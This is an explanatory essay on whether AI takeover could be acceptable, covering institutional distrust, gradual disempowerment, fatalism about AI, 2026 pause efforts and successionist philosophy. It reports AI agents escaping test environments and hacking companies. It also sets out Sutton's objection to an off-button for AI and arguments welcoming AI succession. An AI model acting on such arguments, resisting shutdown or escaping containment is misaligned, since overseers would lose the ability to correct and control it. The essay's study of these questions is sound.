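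Bostrom's calculation supports speed, and relies mostly on an AI that serves people well enough to cure them. But he notes that under his assumptions even a 100% chance of misaligned superintelligence could be tolerable, because a misaligned AI might not kill everyone. His model allows this because it measures the length and quality of people's lives and gives no separate value to governing themselves, so someone who thinks human control matters for its own sake would need a different model.

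### Who would build the AI?

The main reply to people who distrust institutions is that the same institutions would build the AI that escaped human control, so their flaws also make an uncontrolled transition less likely to go well. Companies choose what to train the AI on, how much testing is enough and when to release it. Governments decide what to inspect and which systems to connect to their weapons.

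Ordinary incompetence can be enough to cause trouble. Claude models broke into real companies' systems during Anthropic's tests partly because someone had misconfigured the tests, and Anthropic takes safety unusually seriously.

The objection's strength depends on what is wrong with the institutions. If companies cut corners because they are racing, as Alexander's argument suggests, the AI they build is likely to be less safe. If regulators are merely too cautious, AI may arrive late without being any more dangerous. An accelerationist who distrusts governments and admires technology companies can accept the objection in principle but say it doesn't apply, while someone who distrusts both can't.

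The objection also assumes that an institution's faults affect what it builds, which isn't always true. A mediocre company might produce a decent AI if models pick up decency from human writing. And a brutal government can employ excellent engineers, as the Soviet Union did when it sent the first person into space. But if such a government built a superintelligence that did exactly what its leaders wanted, the result would be the tyranny that makes some people prefer AI takeover.

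Poor institutions could even prevent the growth that accelerationists want. The Oxford economist Jean-Paul Carvalho argues that without suitable measures, especially policies to protect competition and changes to political institutions, AI might not make growth take off and might lead to greater inequality than people have ever experienced.

### When institutions stop needing people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) explains how AI could make institutions worse even if no AI tried to seize power. People influence institutions deliberately by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. Institutions also serve people because they need people to function. A government needs workers to tax, soldiers and police to obey it, and officials to carry out its laws, so even a dictator has some reason to educate people and keep them reasonably content. Companies need workers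 too, and wages turn those workers into customers. In the United States, pay for labour has been about 60% of GDP for over a century.

AI could gradually remove this need. A company that insists on human approval for every decision may lose to one that doesn't, and a country that relies on human officers may fall behind a rival. As AI does more of the work, governments collect more tax from AI profits and less from people. Automated police and soldiers don't refuse to fire on a crowd. Laws may become so complicated that people can't understand them without asking an AI. Companies that gain from replacing people can also spend their profits on lobbying and advertising, which makes the process harder to stop.

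Kulveit and colleagues compare the result to a rentier state, a country whose government lives on revenue from sources such as oil. Such a government can ignore most of its citizens as long as it keeps the army and the elite loyal. The comparison isn't perfect, since Norway was already a democracy when it found oil and has remained one. Rich countries also support pensioners, who do little paid work, but pensioners vote, and the workers who fund their pensions hope to receive pensions later. These cases suggest that established rights can survive for some time after a government stops needing a particular group, but they don't show what would happen if it stopped needing nearly everyone.

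Henry Farrell, a political scientist, points to a similar danger in *How AI Madness Helped Fuel DOGE*, an essay about the Trump administration's cost-cutting programme. If AI makes it easier for a president to get rid of officials who obstruct him, it can also provide the Chinese Communist Party with officials who implement its programme perfectly. Bureaucrats can obstruct terrible policies as well as good ones, although people who complain about them usually have the good ones in mind.

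This mechanism may not operate. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, notes that they assume uninterrupted progress in AI alongside the gradual loss of human power. A war or public backlash could interrupt that progress, or people might notice what was happening while they still had enough influence to stop it.

If Kulveit and colleagues are right, though, the institutions that people think are bad today still depend on the public, and AI would remove that dependence, which is one of the main restraints on them. The argument is also a warning to supporters of slow, human-led development, because humans could keep every official position and still gradually lose control over many years. A slower pace would give people time to prevent this, but Kulveit and colleagues say nobody yet has a concrete, plausible plan for doing so.

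### Would AI replace bureaucracy and politics?

Some people hope that AI will let society do without its clumsy institutions. Andreessen's manifesto calls AI "our alchemy, our Philosopher's Stone". In *AI as Social Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in May 2026, Farrell and the statistician Cosma Shalizi argue that such hopes misunderstand both AI and institutions. They compare large language models, the systems behind chatbots, to markets and bureaucracies because all of them make a complicated society manageable by simplifying it, and every simplification leaves something out.

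The details that a classification system leaves out can determine who benefits from it. In nineteenth-century Chicago, merchants sorted grain into a few broad grades so that buyers didn't have to inspect every load. The owners of the grain elevators then mixed good grain with worse grain until the blend barely qualified for a valuable grade. Farmers felt cheated but had trouble explaining how such a technical-looking system hurt them. Farrell and Shalizi expect people to have similar trouble explaining what AI is doing to them.

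They also argue that bureaucracy is frustrating partly because people want incompatible things from it. A welfare office can't be quick, cheap, hard to cheat and fair to every unusual case at once. An AI could help it do better on several of these, but more information can't settle which to sacrifice when they conflict. That is a political choice, and people who lose from it will object whether an official or an AI makes it.

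Officials' incentives are another problem. In *A Busier Government, Not a Better One*, the economist James Broughel (2026) uses the example of American agencies, which have to invite public comments on proposed rules. A detailed comment used to take a lot of work to write, which suggested that the sender had something at stake. AI makes such comments easy to produce, and agencies may respond by ignoring them. Even before generative AI, investigators concluded that nearly 18 million of the 22 million comments on a 2017 repeal of internet rules were fabricated. Agencies could also use AI to write better justifications for decisions they had already made for other reasons.

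Nick Caputo, the legal scholar whose optimism Broughel criticises, replies that courts, Congress and the public could use AI to check agencies' decisions directly. But somebody would have to give them access and legal power to do so, and Caputo agrees that legal reforms are probably necessary.

Farrell and Shalizi's argument is weaker where they treat AI mainly as a tool. *AI as a social technology by Henry Farell*, a LessWrong post about one of Farrell's talks, says he unduly dismisses the possibility of AGI soon. Farrell and Shalizi also describe language models as producing text that loosely approximates human reasoning, which understates what the systems of late 2026 can do. A superintelligence with real authority might overrule every interest group and override officials' bad incentives. But it would still have to choose whose interests to sacrifice, and people would no longer have a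 say in that choice.

### How accelerationists answer

Some opponents of regulation accept that AI is dangerous and think governments would make it more so. *AI Regulation is Unsafe* argues that governments are poor stewards of the risk, while *Ways I Expect AI Regulation To Increase Extinction Risk* tells very short stories about rules that backfire. Its author doesn't expect all of them to come true, but thinks anyone who proposes a policy should look for its possible downsides. That advice is reasonable, and it applies equally to having no policy. A commenter on *AI Regulation is Unsafe* pointed out that someone can be wary of too much government involvement and still think some regulation is useful.

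Accelerationists can reply that bad institutions may well build bad AI, and that for that reason no single institution should be in charge. If many companies build different AIs, one company's mistakes will do less damage, and customers can abandon the worst products. This is a serious argument against concentrating AI in one national project, particularly for anyone who fears human takeover. But it holds only if no single AI can do irreversible harm, and it leaves the companies in Alexander's trap, where each has a reason to cut back on safety because the others might.

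Accelerationists who trust markets doubt that the trap is that dangerous. A commenter on *Based Beff Jezos and the Accelerationists* thought the main disagreement was over whether markets naturally keep AI aligned. The commenter also disputed the charge that Jezos would accept an AI that killed everyone, saying Jezos thinks a world with less consciousness would be worth less.

Markets give companies a strong reason to please their customers, and most people wouldn't buy an AI that was likely to hurt them. But this influence depends on customers having money, which most people get by working. If AI did nearly all the work, people could keep their influence only by owning a share of the AI economy or receiving part of its income. Some already own shares, but most would need a government to tax the profits and pass the money on, and to keep doing so even after it no longer needed them.

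## Does believing AI cannot be stopped lead people to welcome it?

Some people expect AI to take charge but don't argue that it would govern better than humans. Dean Ball, who runs OpenAI's Strategic Futures team and used to advise the White House on AI, gave a lecture about this attitude at Harvard on 22 October 2026. According to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026), he described a "silent consensus" in the AI industry that machines will replace humans as the driving force behind society.

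Ball says these insiders reason that AI will become more intelligent than people, so it will be better at running companies and governments, and will end up running them. "The silent consensus is not consensus because people agree it is good," he said. He thinks they share it because the outcome feels inevitable. If so, the consensus is a prediction rather than a preference. This is one insider's impression, and Leike disputes it.

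Ball said he despised the consensus. One of his objections is that people who hold it have overestimated how quickly AI would displace workers. He thinks that if someone had described today's AI to them five or ten years ago, they would probably have predicted far more unemployment than there is. This is a good reason to doubt their timing, but a weaker reason to doubt that AI will eventually displace people. An AI that does nine tenths of a job still leaves work for a person, who may lose the job quite suddenly when AI learns the last tenth. Ball admitted he could be wrong. If companies run by AI began to outcompete human ones, he said, many basic tenets of liberalism might have to "go out the window".

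Ball thinks the industry has many ideas for new technology but no attractive vision of future institutions. He had begun to sketch one in August in *Introducing Intelligence Age* (Ball, 2026). He wants a balance of power in which no company, government or small group can dominate everyone else. Human institutions would keep the leading role in world affairs, even if they changed in ways that seem alien now. If an AI did something that could seriously harm bystanders, investigators could trace the action to a responsible person or a human-controlled organisation. At Harvard he also urged people to use AI to expand their own abilities rather than surrender control to it.

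These are aims more than a plan, and Ball says his team has more questions than answers. There may be little time to answer them, because he expects governments to make much of their AI policy amid overlapping emergencies, as he writes in *The Silent Consensus* (Ball, 2026), the essay he adapted from the lecture in November. But he shows that someone can expect superintelligence without accepting AI rule. According to a summary of his interview with the podcaster Robert Wiblin, he thinks some form of superintelligence will very likely arrive within 20 years.

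Ball's description fits the AI developer whom Teslo met in San Francisco well. He is resigned to AI rule because he thinks nobody can stop superintelligence, and Teslo was struck by how casually he said so. She doubts that working on a technology makes people much better at predicting its effect on society.

In a later essay, Teslo describes an interview with Tao Lin, a researcher on Anthropic's safeguards team. Lin expected nearly everyone to become permanently unemployable and dependent on welfare. He agreed that people should be angry with him and everyone else developing AI, but said he lived in a bubble and wouldn't meet them. Neither he nor the developer described the future he expected as something to celebrate.

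### From "unstoppable" to "welcome"

The founders of Mechanize, a start-up that wants to automate all work, made a more theoretical case in their 2025 essay *The future of AI is already written*. One of them is Matthew Barnett, who argued with Greenblatt about the value of AI takeover. They compare humanity to a stream following the easiest path downhill, rather than to a ship with a captain. They note that inventors often make the same discovery independently at about the same time, and that civilisations that had never met developed many of the same tools and institutions. The founders think that AI that replaces workers completely will outcompete AI that only assists them, so somebody will build it, and that people can either speed this up or wait for others to do it.

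Simultaneous invention is good evidence that one inventor's refusal changes little. Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for a telephone on the same day in 1876, so the world would have had telephones without Bell. But no government was trying to prevent the telephone, so the example isn't evidence of what happens when many governments try to prevent a technology.

People often draw a practical conclusion from this kind of determinism:

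1. Somebody will build superintelligence whatever anyone does.
2. Resisting it therefore changes only who builds it.
3. So people should help to build it, or at least welcome it.

Welcoming AI because it cannot be stopped confuses what is unavoidable with what is good. Everyone dies eventually, but few people welcome death for that reason, and doctors work hard to delay it. Accepting what one can't change may spare a person some distress, but that is a reason to stay calm rather than to approve. The Mechanize founders argue separately that full automation would be good because it would make people much richer and speed up medical progress. A reader who rejected that argument could agree that full automation is inevitable and still be unhappy about it.

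Someone who believes AI cannot be stopped can more easily justify helping to build it than welcoming it, since a person can regret a technology and still prefer that careful people build it. Amodei (2026), the head of Anthropic, wrote in September in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that not building AI would deprive humanity of its benefits or leave it to authoritarian powers. He also called building it too fast reckless, so he treats these consequences as a reason to build AI carefully.

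Joining a careful AI company because superintelligence is coming anyway doesn't fit well with fatalism. Joining helps only if it matters who builds superintelligence, and in that case the outcome depends on what people choose. Joining can also speed up the race. Musk helped found OpenAI because he distrusted Google, and some of OpenAI's staff later left to found Anthropic, partly over safety. Each new company was supposed to be more responsible than the last, but each also added a rival for the others to keep up with.

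The argument also doesn't address when AI will arrive or what rules will govern it. Andreessen has compared resistance to AI with Britain's "red flag" laws, which required a man with a flag to walk ahead of a motor vehicle. But John Q (2026) writes in *The red flag (not that one)* that Parliament passed the laws because steam-driven traction engines might frighten horses, and dropped the flag requirement in 1878, before Karl Benz built his first petrol car. Motorists later ignored the speed limits, and Parliament abolished those too in 1931.

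In 1934 cars killed more than 7,000 people in Britain, about 70% of them pedestrians and cyclists, although barely a tenth of households owned a car. The next year the government introduced a 30 mph speed limit in built-up areas, and this time the police enforced it. Deaths fell by more than 10% in the first year. After decades of better roads, cars, driver training and medical care, fewer than 2,000 people a year now die on Britain's roads, and deaths per kilometre travelled have fallen by about 99%.

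Nobody stopped cars from spreading, but people chose to adopt rules, such as speed limits, that saved a great many lives. Those rules came after thousands of deaths, however, and if a superintelligence escaped human control, people might have no chance to add safeguards afterwards.

### A belief that can make itself true

The claim that somebody will build superintelligence regardless is partly a claim about what other people will do, and those people are making similar guesses about everyone else. A simple game shows how this can go wrong. Suppose two AI companies must each decide whether to pause or race, and each values the possible results as follows. (The numbers are invented.)

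| | Rival pauses | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Company pauses** | 3 | 0 |
| **Company races** | 2 | 1 |

Both companies would most like to pause together, but pausing alone is the worst result for either. If a company thinks its rival will pause with probability *p*, pausing is worth 3*p* on average, and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*. Pausing is therefore better only if *p* is above one half. If each company expects the other to race, both will race and conclude that they were right about each other, although both would rather have paused together.

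Trust is harder with more rivals. Suppose a company has six rivals, and the pause fails if any of them races. If each rival is 90% likely to pause, independently of the others, the chance that all six do is about 53%. At 85% each, it falls to 38%, and the company should race.

Now suppose that racing while the rival pauses is worth 4 instead of 2, because the winner gets the whole market. Racing is then worth 1 + 3*p*, which is more than the 3*p* from pausing, whatever the company believes about its rival. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) makes the same comparison. Trust isn't enough to make pausing the better choice here, but if a government could impose a penalty greater than 1 on any company that raced, pausing would always be better.

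It isn't clear which game AI companies are playing. Someone who thinks superintelligence might kill everyone, including the winner, has little reason to value winning alone, but investors who mainly expect profits may value it highly. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, seems to have had the first game in mind when he signed the letter *Pacing the Frontier*. He said it would help establish "common knowledge" that coordination might be necessary, and he wanted companies to start designing ways to coordinate before the government got involved.

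Even people who reject fatalism about AI can believe that its arrival is inevitable. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei (2026) called the belief that doom is inevitable both false and self-fulfilling, but he also called humanity's passage through the arrival of powerful AI "turbulent and inevitable". These statements are compatible because he thinks AI will come but people can decide how well it goes. However, a government that believes powerful AI is inevitable may not try very hard to find out whether that is true.

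The belief that AI cannot be stopped is also convenient for the people who build it. *The Politics Of Superintelligence* (O'Sullivan, 2025) criticises technology leaders for spreading the story that superintelligence is inevitable and that only they can keep humanity safe from it. Kulveit offers a related psychological explanation for successionism. Convenience is a reason to check the evidence for a belief carefully, but it doesn't make the belief false.

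### Have people held back a technology before?

In 1974 a group of leading biologists asked colleagues around the world to postpone certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms. They worried that an altered microbe might escape from a laboratory and spread disease. Scientists largely complied. The following February, at a conference at Asilomar in California, they agreed to resume most of the work under safety rules that were stricter for riskier experiments. The US government issued guidelines in 1976 and relaxed them as the experiments proved safer than people had feared. By 1982 Americans could buy insulin made by engineered bacteria.

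This pause was short and the technology arrived anyway, so determinists can fairly count it as a technology that nobody stopped. But the pause also shows that researchers can wait for safeguards even when a competitor might publish first. These researchers had advantages that AI developers lack. Their field was small, governments provided much of its money, and waiting a few months did them little harm.

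Human cloning has been restrained for longer. Scientists cloned a sheep, Dolly, in 1996, and Chinese researchers announced in 2018 that they had cloned monkeys. Dozens of countries have banned cloning a human baby, and nobody is known to have done it. This kind of restraint doesn't require everyone to obey. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that he had edited the genes of twin girls before birth, a different procedure that broke a similar taboo. A Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison, and no rush of similar experiments followed.

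But few people want a cloned child, cloning often fails or produces unhealthy animals, and it gives a country no military advantage. AI, by contrast, is useful at every stage on the way to superintelligence, and according to Axios, about 40% of the American stock market is tied to expectations about it. Cloning therefore shows that people can leave a feasible technology unused when the rewards are small, but it is much weaker evidence that they could forgo enormous ones.

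More direct evidence comes from AI in 2026. In a July report on *Pacing the Frontier*, Fortune (2026) noted that Anthropic had suspended two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for several weeks to comply with American export controls. OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 and split it into restricted tiers after officials found that it had similar capabilities. The same month, OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped a test environment and hacked at least two companies, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the incident had forced the company to pause its model training.

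Governments and companies can evidently interrupt AI development, at least briefly. Past interruptions were limited and came after signs of danger. They mostly affected releases, and a company can keep improving a model it isn't allowed to sell. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are harder to restrain because nobody can recall every copy of a model after its release.

### The 2026 attempts to slow AI

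In 2026, calls for a slowdown came increasingly from the AI companies themselves. According to Axios, on 4 June Anthropic became the first leading developer to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause. Amodei signed *Pacing the Frontier*, which appeared in July. Altman said OpenAI had helped to shape its wording and that he had discussed the need to slow development with White House officials.

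The letter asked for less than some reports implied. Mowshowitz pointed out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that it requested preparations for a possible slowdown and didn't call for an immediate one. Some signatories went further in personal comments. Leo Gao of OpenAI compared the coming acceleration to a runaway nuclear chain reaction and wrote that people must coordinate to slow the race if they are to survive.

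In September, Amodei said that companies must improve their models' capabilities more slowly so that work on the risks could keep up. In November, his *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) rejected the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster. He thinks the danger depends on how developers train and test their models, whether they can see what a model is doing, and whether they are willing, or legally required, to hold it back.

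His proposals include mandatory risk assessments and independent audits by evaluators working inside the companies, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026). He also suggested letting the government block the training or release of a model, and making companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) describes the waiting period as a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors.

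A 90-day wait would matter most when development was fastest. It could double the time between generations of models if a company could otherwise produce one every three months, but would lengthen it by only about a quarter if each generation took a year. The real delay would be smaller in both cases, because people and older models could keep working during the wait.

People who disagree about almost everything else opposed the November plan. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called it "regulatory capture", meaning that companies would shape the rules to suit themselves. In September he had told CBS News that fears about AI were becoming a panic (*It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, 2026). He said the companies should slow down on their own if they were worried, and that he would rather hold them legally liable for harm than make them seek approval (Constantin,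 *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, 2026).

On the other side, Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, and wrote that nothing about AI's future is inevitable. But he opposed letting the industry regulate itself, especially under the head of the company that was leading the race. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, called Trump foolish for saying that AI needed no regulation, and was just as unwilling to leave the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI.

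These critics disagree about whom to trust with the power to slow AI, but none of them claims that slowing it is impossible. Sacks's advice even assumes that companies can do it voluntarily, although the companies say competition prevents them from acting alone. This pessimism about institutions encourages fatalism, because if one side won't trust regulators and the other won't trust companies, nobody gets the power to slow AI, and it starts to look unstoppable to everyone.

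Many American companies and officials say restraint would fail because they fear China would take the lead if America slowed down. But in November 2023 China joined the United States, Britain and other countries in signing the Bletchley Declaration, which warned that the most capable AI models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". The declaration named "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" as one source of risk.

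The declaration set no binding limits on AI, and a country that is behind in the race may benefit from persuading the leading country to slow down. But China's signature is evidence that its leaders wouldn't simply dismiss the danger, and He Jiankui's prison sentence shows that China will punish its own scientists for crossing a line. To learn whether China would accept limits on AI, other governments would have to propose some, along with a way to check that both sides complied.

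### Expecting disaster and still resisting

Some of the people most certain that superintelligence would be a disaster are the most determined to prevent it. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien, 2026) marks the first anniversary of the book of the same name by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. They celebrate "still being alive and fighting" and give away a thousand electronic copies of it because they want as many people as possible to help.

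In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares are extremely confident about what superintelligence would do, but as the "if" in the title suggests, they don't treat its construction as inevitable. They also reject the idea that the best people should build it first, because they think everyone would die even if a careful company won the race.

In *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines*, Jurkovic (2026) explicitly made his forecast conditional. In November he guessed that superintelligence would most likely arrive by about early 2028 "without any slowdown interventions". Much of his post is about such interventions, though someone who quoted only the date could easily mistake the forecast for fatalism. He recommended persuading companies to slow down or pause without waiting for the government, lobbying California to require them to do so, and lobbying the federal government if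 an incident about ten times as serious as the Hugging Face attack occurred. He wanted all this within six to twelve months.

Teslo's developer and Yudkowsky may both think the odds of stopping AI are poor, but they expect very different outcomes if the effort fails. Suppose a campaign has a 5% chance of preventing superintelligence, and a human-led future is worth 100. If superintelligence would otherwise kill everyone (a future worth 0), the campaign adds 5 to the expected value. If a benevolent AI would instead rule over a comfortable humanity, and someone values that future at 80, the campaign adds only 1. So a person who doesn't much mind AI rule has much less reason to try to stop AI, even if they are no more fatalistic than Yudkowsky.

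This doesn't fully explain the developer's attitude, since his greatest fear was that everybody might die. Jacob Coxon had a similar fear, but according to The Ringer's *The AI Apocalypse Bracket* (2026), he resigned from Anthropic in protest on 8 September 2026 and accused AI companies, particularly Anthropic and OpenAI, of building something that could kill everyone on Earth.

People who are pessimistic about institutions don't necessarily give up either. Jurkovic expects so little of the federal government that he would lobby it only after a major disaster, so he looks for other people who could act in time.

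## Do some people simply think AI would be better than humanity?

Teslo's developer would keep humans in charge if he thought it was possible. Successionists would let AI take over even if they had a choice, because they think an AI future would be worth more than a human one. If their arguments would still hold under wise and honest governments, those arguments don't depend on pessimism about institutions.

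### Sutton's proud parents

Richard Sutton set out his case in a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. It has four steps:

1. No government or organisation gives humanity a single point of view, and people don't agree on how to run the world.
2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
3. They won't stop at human-level intelligence, so they will reach superintelligence.
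4. Over time, the most intelligent things around will gain resources and power.

Sutton concludes that succession to AI, or to humans augmented with AI, is inevitable.

The first step of Sutton's argument, that people don't agree on how to run the world, would hold even if every government were honest, because honest people disagree too. But countries could ban superintelligence without agreeing on that, just as countries that agreed on little else protected the ozone layer together. The last step, that the most intelligent end up with the most power, is doubtful among humans, since the cleverest people rarely hold the most power. The gap between humans and chimpanzees supports Sutton better, but chimpanzees didn't design humans or have any say in what we would want.

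Even if all four steps are right, they only give us reason to expect succession. Sutton has separate reasons for welcoming it. He describes a universe in which dust formed stars, stars made planets, planets gave rise to life, and life is now giving rise to designed beings. Plants and animals copy themselves without understanding how they work, whereas people who design a mind can understand and improve it. So far, though, developers only partly understand the AI models they train. Sutton thinks we can choose to see AIs as our offspring and be proud of them.

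He takes the comparison with children seriously. In an interview extract on Slashdot, he asks whether parents would want a button to turn off a child who did the wrong thing. According to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *What is the future of AI alignment?*, he also argued that treating powerful AI systems as slaves would be unethical. Patel replied that kinship is little reassurance, since Nazis were human and nobody would happily hand power to a future generation of them.

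Sutton does have a low opinion of how humans have managed. He told Patel that the current situation is "pretty bad", that humanity's record is far from perfect, and that ordinary citizens have little control over nation states. He thinks people who feel this way are more open to change. Patel answered that a Russian who was fed up with the tsar should still have asked what would replace him before backing a revolution. Sutton's disappointment explains why he is willing to risk something new, but his story about stars and designed minds doesn't depend on how well governments perform.

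### Faggella's torch

Daniel Faggella defines a worthy successor as an AI so capable and morally valuable that you would rather it, not humanity, decided the future of life. His two main criteria are that the AI is conscious and that it has autopoiesis, which in biology means that a system continually produces and maintains itself. Faggella uses the word to mean the ability to keep evolving and to open up new kinds of experience. In the talk that Vox reported, he compared consciousness to a flame and humanity to the torch that currently carries it, and asked why we shouldn't let AI carry the flame if it could take it much further.

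This argument assumes only that humans are unlikely to be the best minds the universe could ever contain. Someone who loves humanity can accept that, just as a proud parent can hope their children will be cleverer than they are.

Faggella's difficulty is saying what the successor should have more of. In a 2026 discussion of successionism on LessWrong, one critic complained that technologists often answer "complexity" without noticing what that would mean. Kolmogorov complexity, a standard mathematical measure, is the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given piece of data. A novel is fairly easy to compress because its letters and words follow patterns. A random string of the same length has no patterns, so it scores higher, and a universe that maximised complexity by this measure would be full of noise.

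Faggella's own word is "potentia", roughly the full range of powers that allow living things to persist and flourish. A defender in the same discussion understood it as a growing richness of life that respects individual people, not a quantity to maximise. This reading avoids the noise, but it also makes potentia harder to recognise. Faggella wants humanity to step aside only for an AI that deserves it, so someone has to be able to judge whether an AI does.

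### Shiller's case for extinction

The philosopher Derek Shiller, in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (2017), made the most careful argument for replacing humans. He assumes that people will be able to build artificial minds that match ours in every morally important way, and that leaving out our vices will be fairly easy.

He begins with the widely accepted principle that we shouldn't benefit ourselves when future generations would lose far more than we gain. But if a country burns all its coal now, this will affect who meets whom and when they have children, so in two centuries its citizens will be different people from those who would otherwise have existed. They can't complain that the country made them worse off, because without its decision they wouldn't exist. Philosophers call this the non-identity problem. Most people still think the country did wrong, so the wrong can't lie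 in harming particular individuals.

Shiller thinks the wrong in making the future worse must lie in choosing a future with less well-being over one with more. If so, we have just as much reason to make the future better as to avoid making it worse, at least when we would sacrifice comparatively little. Once artificial beings can live much better lives than humans and use resources more efficiently, he concludes, "we should engineer the extinction of the human race" and leave our resources to them.

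He doesn't propose killing anyone or forcing the change on people who oppose it. Each generation could be smaller than the last, and people would keep their right to have children. He leaves open whether replacing ourselves is a duty or merely the decent thing to do.

Shiller considers several objections. One is that medicine and genetics could improve humans instead. He replies that building new minds will probably be easier than improving existing ones, and that even perfect humans would need a lot of farmland. Another objection is that humans add to the world's diversity. He thinks artificial beings could be far more varied, and that a small number of humans could remain to add variety.

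He calls us "aggressive, callous, and cruel to each other", and he also counts joint pain and ageing against us. He blames evolution for these faults, which no reform of government would remove. The case for replacing humans could be made even without these faults. Suppose the land and energy that support one human, whose life is worth 9 out of 10, could support five artificial beings whose lives are also worth 9. Anyone who thinks more good lives are better than fewer would then have a reason to replace humans.

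The weakest part is the claim that we would lose little by going extinct. Shiller expects the last humans to have the company of their artificial progeny, but many people want grandchildren and want their culture to continue. In *Why we should create artificial offspring*, Danaher offers a possible answer. He argues that our lives gain meaning from a "collective afterlife" of human-like lives that go on after we die, and that artificial offspring could provide it. This argument doesn't require a low opinion of humans. But people who can't see a machine as their descendant would still lose a lot.

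Shiller also finds it about equally plausible that we should end all animal life on Earth, to spare wild animals suffering and free up resources. Many readers will take this as a sign that one of his premises is wrong. He accepts that sceptics may read the whole argument this way, but asks them to say which premise they reject.

### Is it arbitrary to prefer humans?

Matthew Barnett makes the more modest claim that it is arbitrary, from an impartial point of view, to give human values priority over those of AIs. He thinks this because he expects AIs to be conscious and to share many of our social and moral concepts, even if their aims differ from ours. He already respects the freedom of people whose values he strongly dislikes, and he would extend the same respect to AIs.

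Barnett doesn't want humans to die out. He expects AIs to seek legal rights, take jobs, own property and trade with people. He wouldn't accept an increase of about 40 percentage points in the risk of extinction to cure ageing. He does say he has little faith in human kindness compared with that of an ordinary unaligned AI. But someone with great faith in human kindness could still agree with his main claim, because they admire the kindness and may not care which species it comes from.

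Respecting AIs could still give them control, because they can copy themselves. If a million AIs could vote and their number doubled every month, they would outnumber humans in a little over a year. Human children also replace their parents eventually, but it takes decades, and the parents bring them up.

In *Why I am not a successionist*, Nina Panickssery agrees with Barnett that it would be hard to justify a definition of moral value that required biological humans. But she opposes succession because she prefers her own kind, just as she prefers her family to strangers with similar traits.

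Larry Page's charge of "speciesism" is aimed at this attitude, and racists have defended themselves in similar terms. But a racist wrongs people who already exist, while someone who declines to build a superior AI wrongs nobody, just as a couple who decide against a third child don't wrong that child. This reply gets weaker once conscious AIs exist, because preferring your own kind doesn't entitle you to enslave others. One participant in the LessWrong discussion worried that keeping humans in control might create enormous suffering among AIs. That is a good reason to treat such AIs well or to avoid creating them, and people could do either without giving up control.

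Sigal Samuel objects in Vox to the idea that anyone can rank species from a cosmic point of view. She argues that value is always value to someone, and that "we're valuable to us." Her argument is strong against people who claim to speak for the universe, since the universe has no preferences, but weaker against Shiller, because if his artificial beings are conscious, their lives will be valuable to them.

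Several theories of ethics imply that an AI could matter more than a person, and the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel discusses some of them in *Superhuman Moral Standing*. If moral standing depends on the capacity for pleasure, a machine capable of vastly more happiness than a person might deserve much greater weight. If it depends on the ability to reason, so might a machine that reasons vastly better. Someone who thinks all people count equally, regardless of intelligence or happiness, can reject both conclusions by holding that everyone above some threshold has equal standing and that humans are already above it.

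Samuel's argument could also help the other side. The critic who wrote about complexity urged people to be territorial and protect their place in the universe without having to prove they deserve it. A commenter asked why AIs shouldn't then claim the whole universe for themselves. If everyone may pursue their own interests, the strongest will win. Humans can answer that this is one more reason not to create a stronger rival.

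### A dislike of people

Disappointment in humanity may lead people to these arguments, even if the arguments don't depend on it. In the interview *What’s driving transhumanism to become more popular these days?* (2026), the philosopher Shannon Vallor says we are "at a low point in our ability to place faith in our fellow humans". She blames loneliness, exhaustion and the breakdown of institutions and local networks of care. In her view, some people present their loss of faith as a more enlightened way of thinking.

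A contributor to the LessWrong discussion suggested that San Francisco encourages the view that AI would be better than humanity, because the human parts of the city, such as its homelessness and ineffective local government, look like failures, while its driverless cars look impressive.

Both explanations are plausible, and Sutton's remarks to Patel fit them. But many people are lonely or have a bad city government, and very few of them want AI to replace humanity, so something else must also contribute, perhaps a habit of thinking about value in very abstract terms. A belief that grew out of disappointment could still be true.

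### Would the successors feel anything?

If AI isn't conscious, a civilisation of intelligent machines could fill the galaxy with no one there to enjoy it. The neuroscientist Anil Seth considers conscious AI unlikely on current trajectories. In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, he argues that consciousness depends on our nature as living organisms, so better computation may not be enough to produce it. He thinks conscious AI becomes more plausible as AI becomes more like a brain or a living thing.

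Some people who doubt AI consciousness argue that it requires autopoiesis and that AI systems lack autopoiesis. In *Minimal Autopoiesis in an AI System*, Schwitzgebel says he doesn't see why consciousness should require it, and describes a simple AI system that would be autopoietic anyway. If consciousness does require autopoiesis, Faggella's second criterion would be a condition for his first.

Many sympathisers think that whether humanity should step aside for AI depends on whether the AI is conscious. In *If They're Conscious, We Should Step Aside*, Faggella interviews the cosmologist Martin Rees, who sees humanity as a stepping stone between Darwinian life and a new, designed form of intelligence.

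Shiller replies that doubts about consciousness don't answer the moral question, because we would still have to decide what to do if AIs turned out to be conscious. He is right, but the doubts matter a great deal for anyone deciding now, because if humanity gave way to a machine that felt nothing, nobody would be left to notice the mistake. We can't settle the doubts by asking an AI, since one that learned from human writing would probably talk about its feelings whether or not it had any.

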